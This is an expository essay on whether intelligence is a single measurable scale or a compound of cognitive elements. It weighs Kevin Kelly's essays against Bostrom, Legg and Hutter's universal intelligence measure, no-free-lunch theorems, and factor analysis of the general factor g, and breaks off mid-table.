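# Is Intelligence a Compound? Single Scales, Cognitive Elements and the Idea of a Periodic Table

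## The claim that intelligence is a compound

On one view, intelligence is a compound of many distinct mental components, such as long-term memory, spatial awareness and logical deduction, and each kind of mind combines its own selection of them in its own way. This view competes with the idea, which people often hold, that intelligence is a single quantity. On that idea, a mouse has a little intelligence, a person has more, and a machine might one day have more still.

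Kevin Kelly, described by the Long Now Foundation as a co-founder of the organization and the founding editor of *Wired*, has presented the compound view to a general audience in three essays. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (Kelly, 2017) argues against the expectation that machines will soon outrank people in intelligence. *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (Kelly, 2025), published on his blog, The Technium, states the view in chemical terms. *Three Modes of Cognition* (Kelly, 2026) names three components that he is confident human intelligence includes. The essays contain arguments and analogies but no experiments, so testing the view requires evidence from psychology, animal research and tests of AI systems.

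### The ladder view

Kelly argues against the ladder view, which ranks animals, humans and machines on one scale of intelligence. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that far exceed human thinking. Kelly describes Bostrom's chart as a straight line with a small animal near one end and a genius near the other, as if intelligence could be measured like loudness in decibels. Such a line is easy to extend past the genius.

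Bostrom presented the same picture in a TED talk, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published an excerpt. In his account, AI starts at zero and takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of a "village idiot". A few moments later it has passed the physicist Ed Witten. Bostrom's argument depends on placing the dullest and cleverest humans so close together on the scale that a machine which reaches one will soon overtake the other.

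He took the comparison from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as Brundage points out in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of the book. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together at the left of a line that continues to the right. He uses anatomy to justify the small gap between the two humans. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ far less in design from each other than from a chimpanzee's. He also recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right. In Yudkowsky's account, the two men disagreed about the spacing, but neither questioned the use of a single line.

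Defenders of the ladder view can hold a less crude version than the one Kelly sketches. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject the view, but they define it more carefully, as the claim that all intelligent beings can, at least roughly, be ordered from less to more intelligent. They quote Bostrom's admission that bats interpret sonar better than people do, that calculators beat people at arithmetic and that chess programs beat them at chess. A defender of the ladder can therefore accept that animals and machines outperform people at many specific tasks and still claim that general intellectual ability has an order. Bostrom claimed in 2014 that the best AI system stood far below humans on any reasonable measure of that general ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the view concerns ranking and implies nothing about the speed of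 progress. However, forecasters who expect intelligence to grow exponentially do depend on the view, because they need a quantity to plot.

### Kelly's alternative

Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence with the old ladder of evolution, on which fish led to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to humans. Biologists have abandoned that ladder. Kelly prefers a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas, who drew the tree of life as a disk with the earliest organisms at the centre and all living species around the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans are all on the rim because each is the product of some three billion years of unbroken reproduction.

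He thinks minds are like that too. He challenges the reader to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, by intelligence, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. He considers whether they all have the same general intelligence, but says that nobody has a single metric to test this. Zoologists have many metrics for many types of cognition. In his example, a squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and combines that memory with other abilities that are weak by human standards.

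He replaces the line with "a complex of many types and modes of cognition, each one a continuum". He compares intelligence to a symphony, whose instruments differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as loudness, and to an ecosystem whose members depend on one another. He also calls it a "society of minds", a phrase he borrows from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. From this he infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also infers that no mind can be best at everything, because engineers must always trade one strength against another, and that the human mind, which people take to be general-purpose, is a very specific product of one species' history. He therefore expects AI to branch into many unfamiliar kinds of mind, and sketches more than two dozen, from a slow mind with a vast memory to a hive mind unaware that it is a hive.

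The rest of the 2017 essay covers whether silicon can reproduce human thought, whether intelligence has an upper limit, and how much of science is thinking rather than experiment. These questions have little to do with scales or parts. Near the end, Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence.

A sympathetic reader at The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, summed up the error Kelly attacks as "false reification", the belief that intelligence is a bounded and unified concept that works like a thing. The summary is apt but ambiguous. Saying that intelligence is not one thing can mean that no single number measures it or that it has components, and in 2017 Kelly meant both.

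By 2025 Kelly was putting more emphasis on the components. His essay on The Technium starts from the history of electricity, whose pioneers used it long before they understood it and were mostly wrong about what it was. He writes that people once thought of electricity as an elemental force that varied only in amount, and that they now think of intelligence the same way. He then compares intelligence to water, which passed for an element until experimenters split it into hydrogen and oxygen, with the help of electric current in Kelly's telling. He thinks it very probable that intelligence will also turn out to be a "derivative compound", with cognitive elements combined "in a complex system unique to each species of mind". The water analogy shows more clearly than the symphony or the ecosystem that a compound can differ in kind from its ingredients, since hydrogen and oxygen are gases and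 neither is a weak or partial form of water. Kelly likewise expects the properties that emerge from the elements of thought to be obscure and hard to visualise, even after researchers have identified every element.

His examples of elements are long-term memory, spatial awareness, logical deduction, advance planning and pattern perception. He says there may be dozens or hundreds, and nobody yet knows what they are. He had a chatbot draft a chart of 49 as a prototype. Animals already have different combinations of elements, and some may exceed humans in one, such as long-term memory, while lacking others altogether. He expects engineers to build AIs with different elements in different strengths, producing thousands of types of mind.

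Kelly's essay of February 2026 is more practical. He begins with "Intelligence is not elemental" and proposes three general classes of cognition to work with until the elements are known.

- Knowledge reasoning is what large language models do after training on enormous amounts of text. He judged that it already greatly exceeded human book-learning.
- World sense is a grasp of how physical objects behave in space and time: that they fall, bounce and flow, and that they go on existing when nobody can see them. Systems acquire it from video and driving data more than from text, and it is what steers Waymo's driverless cars. Kelly thought AI had some of it but too little for a flood of robots.
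- Continuous learning is the ability to improve on the job by remembering mistakes and corrections. He considered it absent from the AI of that month, and gave its absence as a major reason why AI agents had not replaced human workers.

Kelly writes that many jobs do not need all three modes. For example, driving takes mainly world sense, and answering questions takes mainly knowledge. But he also thinks that much of the work people want done requires learning on the job. He speaks of a "Knowledge IQ", a "World IQ" and a "Learning IQ", so he accepts that a system can have more or less of each mode, but he objects to a single quantity for intelligence as a whole. He is less clear about whether the modes are themselves elements. He first presents them as broad classes to use until someone finds the elements, but by the end of the essay he counts them among the "elemental particles of cognition".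 Yet he also says that world sense requires layers of other cognitive elements underneath it.

### Scale, profile, element and compound

That wavering is a reason to fix some terms, and a loaf of bread will do to illustrate all of them.

A *single scale* is a measure that gives every mind one number, so that anyone can rank any two. Weight is such a scale for bread, because for any two loaves, either one is heavier or they weigh the same.

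An *ability profile* lists a mind's scores on several abilities without adding them up. A judge at a village show produces something similar when she gives each loaf separate marks for crust, softness, flavour and how well it keeps. A sourdough might get nine for flavour and four for softness, and a soft white loaf the reverse. To rank the two loaves from her marks, someone must first decide how much each quality counts.

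A *cognitive element*, or primitive, is a proposed basic part of cognition that is used in many tasks and has no simpler cognitive parts. For a baker, the elements of bread are flour, water, yeast and salt. Flour is also used in pancakes and pasta, and bakers don't make it from simpler ingredients. A chemist could separate it into starch and protein, but flour is still basic to baking. Similarly, a cognitive element may involve millions of neurons and still count as basic, as long as none of its parts is itself a piece of cognition.

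A *compound* is a whole whose properties depend on how its parts are joined, not only on how much of each there is. Dough made from flour, water, yeast and salt becomes a hard, flat slab if it is baked at once, but a loaf if it rises first. A bag of coins is not a compound in this sense, because its value depends only on how many of each coin it holds.

The easiest mistake is to treat a list of abilities on which minds differ as a list of what minds consist of. The judge marks loaves on qualities such as crust, softness and flavour, which are not ingredients. Yeast affects both softness and flavour, and flavour depends on all four ingredients, so finding that loaves differ in four ways does not show that they contain four things.

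Kelly's elements are less self-contained than flour, which is the same in any recipe. In the 2025 essay he likens them to molecules in a living cell, always changing from one form to another, and calls them "flow states that appear in a thought cycle". Each is partly defined by the others, and one can describe it only by the modes of thought that come before and after it.

### Three claims

With the terms in place, three separate claims come apart in the essays:

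- No single scale orders all minds.
- Intelligence consists of distinct parts.
- The parts fit into a table that predicts, so that an element's place in it tells researchers something they had not yet observed.

Kelly moves between them without saying so. In 2017 he went straight from "Intelligence is not a single dimension" to the many types and modes that make it up. In 2025 he wrote that intelligence is "compounded along multiple dimensions", which combines the scale and the parts in one phrase. He ended by saying that physicists needed most of the periodic table before they could make falsifiable predictions about atoms, and that a theory of intelligence will likewise need its elements first.

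A thing can have many dimensions without having parts. A box carved from one block of wood has length, width and height, but these are not pieces that can be removed separately. There may also be no obvious way to rank a long, low box and a tall, narrow one by size, since skis fit in one and a lamp in the other. So even proving that minds differ along a hundred dimensions would not show whether they have elements.

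Something made of parts can still be measured on a single scale. An engine has pistons, valves and a crankshaft, and it runs only if they are put together correctly, but a buyer can rank any two engines by horsepower. Horsepower is useful even though it leaves out noise and fuel consumption. Similarly, water, Kelly's favourite example of a compound, consists of hydrogen and oxygen but can be measured in litres.

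Some writers on intelligence hold one claim without the other. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, makes a claim about parts when he calls intelligence just a name for being better at many mental tasks "by using many good mental modules". But he then asks how fast one project could increase its intelligence compared with the rest of the world, so he still treats intelligence as something a project can have more of. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the single scale because an intelligent being can face so many different goals and environments, and their argument does not require a list of parts.

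The claim that intelligence has a periodic table is the most demanding, and it depends on the claim that intelligence has parts. But intelligence could have parts that don't form a predictive table. A cook can sort sixty ingredients by name, price or colour, and none of these arrangements will tell her how a missing ingredient would taste. Nor would a predictive table settle whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since chemists have a periodic table and also weigh every substance in grams.

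We can assess whether one scale can order all minds by drawing on measurement theory, the correlations among human test scores, comparisons between species and the benchmark results of language models. Experiments that separate one mental operation from another bear on whether intelligence has parts. The case for a periodic table depends on whether any ordering of the proposed elements has led to a correct prediction.

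## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Ranking minds on one scale requires a total order, in which any two items either tie or have one above the other. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X must also be above Z. People's heights form a total order. A partial order also follows this second rule, but it leaves some pairs unranked. In family descent, for example, a grandmother comes before her daughter and her granddaughter, but two cousins neither precede each other nor tie.

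### Dominance and weights

Suppose a tester scores three minds on memory, deduction and planning, and then adds up the scores in two ways.

| Mind | Memory | Deduction | Planning | Total with memory counted twice | Total with deduction counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 5 | 26 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5 | 21 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |

One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, because A has the better memory and B is better at deduction. They tie at 17 if the tester counts every ability once, but A wins by 26 to 21 if she counts memory twice, and B wins by 25 to 20 if she counts deduction twice.

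No choice of positive weights puts C above A or B. For any number of minds and abilities, a mind that dominates another ranks above it under all positive weights. If two minds have different scores and neither dominates, which one ranks higher depends on the weights. So only the rankings that follow from dominance are independent of anyone's view of which abilities matter most.

In the other cases, a ranking based on equal weights depends on how the tester marks each test, so equal weights are not neutral. If she makes high marks in memory harder to earn, A's 9 might become a 6 while the three minds keep their order on memory. B then beats A by 17 to 14 under equal weights. A and B still dominate C, because dominance depends only on which mind does better at each ability, not by how much.

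Dominance may leave most pairs of minds unranked. If three abilities varied independently, like separate coin tosses, the chance that one of two minds would win on all three would be one in four. With ten, it would be one in 512. Dominance is more common when abilities rise and fall together, as human test scores tend to do. How far minds can be ranked therefore depends partly on how their abilities vary together and partly on which abilities the tester includes.

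### The case against a single number

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice of weights is clearly better than its rivals. Their argument, from February 2026, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider.
2. A mind can be good at achieving one type of goal in one type of environment and bad at achieving another type of goal elsewhere.
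3. There are a great many possible types of goal and environment, on any reasonable way of counting them.
4. Nobody has a definitive way to sort these goals and environments into types and weight them against each other.
5. Therefore, any single number for general intelligence depends on arbitrary choices.

The premises about variety are hard to dispute. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that human success also depends on a narrow set of conditions. They say that faulting a language model for failing in a desert without electricity is like a dolphin faulting people for their poor skills in the sea.

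Most of the dispute is about how to weight different abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a researcher who sorts all mental work into types of task, gives each type a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results. Her formula might give a low total to any system that fails badly at something important, however well it does elsewhere. This Model X might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but they say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. For example, psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no straightforward way to decide how much weight each should get relative to the other.

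They accept that the problem would shrink if researchers could measure a single real capacity behind performance in many domains, because each task could then be weighted by how much it depended on that capacity. But they doubt that such a capacity exists. Seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet they see no clear reason to group this ability with solving verbal puzzles. A measure that left out vision would omit a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

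The argument works well against a precise score and less well against a rough ranking. Models X and Y may rank A and B differently but both place them above C. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible measures rank a pair the same way, it matters little that each measure is arbitrary. A purpose can also supply the weights. An employer who wants a bookkeeper has a good reason to count arithmetic and ignore throwing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this too, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. These points narrow their conclusion to the claim that no one ranking covers every pair of minds for every purpose.

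### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to find weights that aren't arbitrary. They start from almost the same definition of intelligence as Chilson and Schwitzgebel, but they propose a single number that could apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a robot:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

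The result, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. The other terms have these meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. Its inner workings make no difference to its score.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It includes the goal, because it pays a reward for success.
- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules, which may include chance, and that pay a limited total reward.
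- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that needs a program 20 bits longer than another's counts about a million times less.

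Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, produces the same four numbers and then 58, but the test counts 10 as correct. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

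The measure gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score. Deep Blue gets high rewards at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and the machine achieves little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a rudimentary learner that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded after which observations. This learner repeats the best-rewarded action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. A version with a longer memory ranks higher because it can also learn, for example, that alternating between two actions brings more reward. A version that looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still.

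These improvements on the simple learner are easy to rank because each new agent can exploit the patterns that the previous one could, and others. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses. No one can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. A practical test could therefore only approximate Legg and Hutter's definition.

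The measure of complexity involves a choice, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms on the reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching machines changes the complexity of everything by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the switch could change which of two agents scored higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple.

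Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. They invent an environment that gives no reward forever if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine for the measure that gives this environment, for example, 99% of the total weight. Scores in their version run between 0 and 1, so AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. With a related method, they can bring any agent that follows a computable rule, including one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score.

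The fixed limit on changes in complexity doesn't prevent this, because a difference of 20 bits in K changes a weight by a factor of about a million. A poor choice of machine does less harm when the task is to predict a sequence, since it adds only a limited number of mistakes and the predictor recovers. However, an agent whose first action leads to zero reward forever cannot recover.

It is hard to write a rule that excludes rigged machines like Leike and Hutter's, even though they agree that theirs are unnatural. One idea is to allow only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine. But one rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and it still makes AIXI follow a prescribed policy for as long as AIXI expects a reward above one-thousandth. Someone also has to choose the standard machine, so the rule only moves the choice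 from one machine to another, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

Legg and Hutter's formula therefore doesn't overcome Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights, because choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing between Model X and Model Y. But Leike and Hutter's examples show only that some choices give absurd rankings, not that all sensible choices disagree. Simple machines might still give similar rankings of very capable agents, as Legg and Hutter expected.

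Dominance doesn't need weights, but Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates any other over the full set of computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment leads them to that point and then rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. A game from Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper illustrates this. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?" and hands over the note each time the player says yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes and dies, while an exceptionally dim one may not have noticed the pattern and may survive by saying no.

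A list of every possible environment contains many traps like this one, so dominance is useful only after someone has limited the list. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about driving. AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, so no passenger would want it to drive. Google's driverless car system would do better than AIXI on the road but worse in environments unrelated to driving.

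### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Legg and Hutter also reply to critics who think that the no-free-lunch theorems about learning and search make universal intelligence impossible. According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), all classification methods have the same average error on new cases if every possible pattern in the world is equally likely.

For example, suppose a program has learned from labelled examples to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and now has to classify three new mushrooms. The three could turn out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, the program will get one and a half right on average, whether it follows a careful rule or guesses. If the careful rule gets all three right in one case, it gets all three wrong in the opposite case.

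A version in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) concerns a single learner and states that any learner will fail at some task. The proof averages over all possible ways to label the cases. If at least half the cases are unseen, the learner gets half of those wrong on average, so its average error is at least a quarter. Its error must therefore be at least that high on at least one labelling. This means no learner can learn anything without ruling out some possibilities in advance.

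The no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all minds are equally intelligent in the actual world. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely search problems, the theorem holds if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the answers to any problem among its possible inputs gives another problem in the set. For example, a walker looking for the highest point on a map has reason to go uphill, because nearby places usually have similar heights. If someone cut the map into tiny squares and shuffled them, this method would be no better than wandering at random. Real landscapes don't look like shuffled maps. Igel and Toussaint report that only a negligible share of possible sets meet the condition, and that practical problems are unlikely to do so.

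Legg and Hutter reply that the usual no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight all environments equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) supports them on a related problem, proving that when simpler problems get more weight, some search methods do better than others if the search space is large enough, though the advantage may be small.

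The theorems support Chilson and Schwitzgebel to the extent that any ranking of minds has to assume something about which problems count. They don't show that a mind must get worse at one useful task to get better at another. A system could improve at chess, driving and medicine together, and the losses that keep its average performance unchanged could all occur in patternless worlds that nobody lives in.

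### The meaning of "smarter than humans"

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. This is much stronger than the claim that some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied with an example from baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. A centre fielder needs several separate skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and distinguishing balls from strikes. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is far better than Felten at each of these, so it makes perfect sense to say that they are better centre fielders than he is. He argues that intelligence may likewise have many dimensions, and that one mind may still be more intelligent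 than another by being superior in all of them.

This refutes the inference. In the table above, A and B are each smarter than C whatever weights we give their three separate abilities. A commenter on Felten's post fairly objected that people know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, but may not be able to do the same for intelligence. Without an agreed list of skills, it is hard to establish that a machine dominates people. But Kelly's argument requires that claim to be meaningless, and being hard to check doesn't make it so.

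Kelly relies on this meaning himself when he predicts that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". His prediction that no machine will dominate people could turn out true or false, so he can't consistently treat the idea as meaningless.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell agrees that intelligence has several facets and that it is meaningless to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But he says that a machine could exceed people in all relevant dimensions, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards. The comparison is limited to relevant dimensions, meaning abilities that someone has a reason to care about, because no agent can be superior in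 every possible environment.

Russell thinks even this is more than he needs. He notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. If Kelly were right, people would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" would have no meaning. Russell says this would not help chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it, or the species that people have already wiped out.

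In an article for Project Syndicate, Campanella (2024) makes a similar comparison with gorillas, called the "gorilla problem". Ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage some ten million years ago, and humans and gorillas still share almost 98% of their genes. Humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, while gorillas stayed as they were. Campanella worries that a new form of intelligence could leave humans in the gorillas' position.

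*Book Review*, a post about Russell's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, endorses the chimpanzee argument. The reviewer reads Russell as saying that people are smarter than chimpanzees for all practical purposes, even if an expert calls the comparison meaningless. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that something about human brains has made unprecedented achievements possible, and that machines with more of it could be dangerous before anyone defines it exactly. It compares the danger to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry.

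These arguments depend on power as well as intelligence. People decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas, not the other way round. If the question is which side would win a conflict, the abilities that count are the ones that help it win, and a better memory for digits may help very little. But success of this kind isn't a general scale of intelligence. Legg and Hutter joke that if survival or number of offspring were the test, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Kelly could therefore accept that people have power over chimpanzees and still deny that a single number explains it. But he can't dismiss the risk from AI because there is no such number, since a machine could gain power over people even if nobody could give it a total score.

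### Whether trade-offs protect human strengths

Kelly bases his prediction that no machine will beat people at everything on his maxim about engineering trade-offs. In his view, a mind that did everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, and specialists would beat it at each task. He supports this with the history of machines since the industrial revolution. Machines as a class can outdo a person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average human at everything that person does.

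Trade-offs are common in engineering, but they apply within a budget. An engineer who designs a mind by dividing 15 points equally among memory, deduction and planning can raise one only by lowering another. An engineer with 60 points faces the same kind of trade-off, but he can give 20 to each and do better on all three. A mind with all 60 points in memory would still beat his at memory. Kelly's maxim can therefore hold for the two 60-point minds even though the balanced one beats the 15-point mind on every ability. Similarly, a modern laptop can outperform a calculator, a word processor and a games console from the early 1980s at each of their jobs, although more specialised modern equipment can outperform the laptop.

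The maxim protects people only if human brains are already as good at some tasks as any general system could be. Kelly comes closest to arguing this when he says that the human mind is itself specialised, since a specialised mind might be hard to beat at what it evolved to do. But evolution had its own constraints, and a specialised mind isn't necessarily the best possible one. Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence, but he offers no evidence that they are. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

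The comparison with machines is also less convincing for software than for cranes and racing cars. A crane needs weight and a racing car has to avoid it, so a vehicle that is both will do both jobs badly. A chess program does not play worse because a calculator is stored on the same computer. Felten observes that AI developers have mostly built separate solutions for separate problems, and he thinks machine intelligence may always be a bundle of different capabilities. Such a bundle could cover a wide range of tasks without using one method for all of them. It would still need to recognise which part suits a new problem, which could be hard, but Kelly would need to show that nobody can overcome this technical difficulty.

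AI in early 2026 had the uneven profile that Kelly describes. In February, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI systems struggled to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to perform feats of manual dexterity, but they also cited work from 2024 in which language models scored above the human average on IQ-type tests. They call this combination "strange intelligence" because strengths and failures appear together in patterns that are unfamiliar in people. Kelly's assessment of book-learning and continuous learning, from the same month, was just as mixed. By these assessments, neither people nor machines were better at everything, so anyone who called one side smarter overall first had to decide how much weight to give each ability.

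Strange errors are a poor guide to a system's other abilities. Image classifiers can fail on pictures that look ordinary to a person, and critics take such mistakes as proof that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. If abilities are separate, a bad failure shows a weakness in one ability and leaves open how strong the others are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same rule to successes, so a high IQ score doesn't show that a system is capable outside the kind of puzzle in the test.

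Kelly's trade-offs would produce an uneven profile of abilities, but so would developers solving some problems before others. Felten expected a long period in which machines would be better at some aspects of intelligence and people at others, with machines moving ahead in more of them over time. Kelly's own lists fit that forecast. In 2017 he credited machines with superhuman arithmetic and memory, and by 2026 he had added knowledge reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and AI architectures differ. That is possible, but neither they nor Kelly identify an ability that a machine could gain only by becoming worse than people at another. To support the trade-off premise, researchers would have to find such a pair of abilities and show that more computing power, better training or an added component could not remove the conflict.

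## The general factor in human test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have nothing in common. This correlation is the best evidence for putting people on a single scale of intelligence.

### The positive manifold

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, correlated children's results in different school subjects. A correlation is 1 if two sets of results rise in perfect step and 0 if neither helps to predict the other. Classics correlated .83 with French and .70 with mathematics. The ability to tell notes apart by pitch correlated more with classics (.66) than with music (.40). All fifteen correlations among his six measures were positive.

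Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016) describe it in *Process Overlap Theory* as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, found in hundreds of studies. For example, when a group of Scots took the eleven parts of a Wechsler intelligence scale, all 55 correlations between their scores were positive. The lowest was .14, between repeating digits and assembling objects, and the highest was .72, between vocabulary and general information.

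*g versus c* reports many exceptions in an archive of hundreds of test results, where correlations between items are low, zero or even negative. It suggests that such items may be "rotten apples" that test makers should remove. If test makers do remove them, the positive manifold results partly from how they select items. However, Kovacs and Conway point to tests of working memory, which is the capacity to keep information in mind while doing something else. In one such test, people read sentences aloud and try to remember the last word of each. These tests correlate even though psychologists designed them from a theory of memory and never required them to correlate.

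### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many tests with a few unobserved variables, called factors. In Spearman's version, each score depends on one general factor, *g*, and on something specific to the test, including measurement error. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the factor. If *g* is all that two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

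Suppose a psychologist gives four tests to a large group and finds these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | .56 | | |
| Mental rotation | .48 | .42 | |
| Digit span | .40 | .35 | .30 |

She can extract the general factor with a calculator:

1. She multiplies vocabulary's correlations with number series and mental rotation (.56 × .48) and divides by the correlation between those two tests (.42). The loadings of number series and mental rotation cancel out, which leaves the square of vocabulary's loading, .64. Vocabulary therefore has a loading of .8.
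2. She divides vocabulary's correlations with the other tests by .8. This gives loadings of .7 for number series, .6 for mental rotation and .5 for digit span.
3. She checks the two correlations she hasn't used. Digit span should correlate .7 × .5 = .35 with number series and .6 × .5 = .30 with mental rotation, and it does.
4. She squares the loadings to find how much of the variation in each test the factor accounts for. The average of .64, .49, .36 and .25 is about 44%.

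Real correlations never fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit them best. The result in step 4 is realistic, since *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40% to 60%.

The psychologist can then estimate each person's standing on *g* by giving more weight to the tests with higher loadings. This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights, because the weights come from the data. But they also depend on the choice of tests and on who took them. Six vocabulary tests and one spatial test would produce a general factor that mostly reflected vocabulary.

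Kovacs and Conway stress that when all the correlations are positive, there must mathematically be a general factor on which every test loads positively. Finding such a factor therefore adds nothing to the discovery that the correlations are positive. Step 3, however, is a real test, because the correlations could have failed it.

### The same correlations without a general cause

Spearman took *g* to be a real cause of test performance. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require such a cause. Thomson proposed that the mind has a great many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. In this model, two tests correlate because they share some bonds.

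Suppose there are 10,000 processes that vary equally from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the strengths of the processes the test uses. Vocabulary uses each process with probability .64, number series with probability .49, mental rotation with .36 and digit span with .25. Vocabulary then uses about 6,400 processes and number series about 4,900. They share about 3,136, because .64 × .49 = .3136. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136 / 5,600 = .56.

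In general, if two tests use each process with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their correlation is √(p₁p₂). The number of processes cancels out, although it has to be large for chance to even out. The psychologist's whole table comes out the same on both theories:

| Pair of tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: processes shared | Thomson: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number series | .8 × .7 = .56 | 3,136 | .56 |
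| Vocabulary and mental rotation | .8 × .6 = .48 | 2,304 | .48 |
| Vocabulary and digit span | .8 × .5 = .40 | 1,600 | .40 |
| Number series and mental rotation | .7 × .6 = .42 | 1,764 | .42 |
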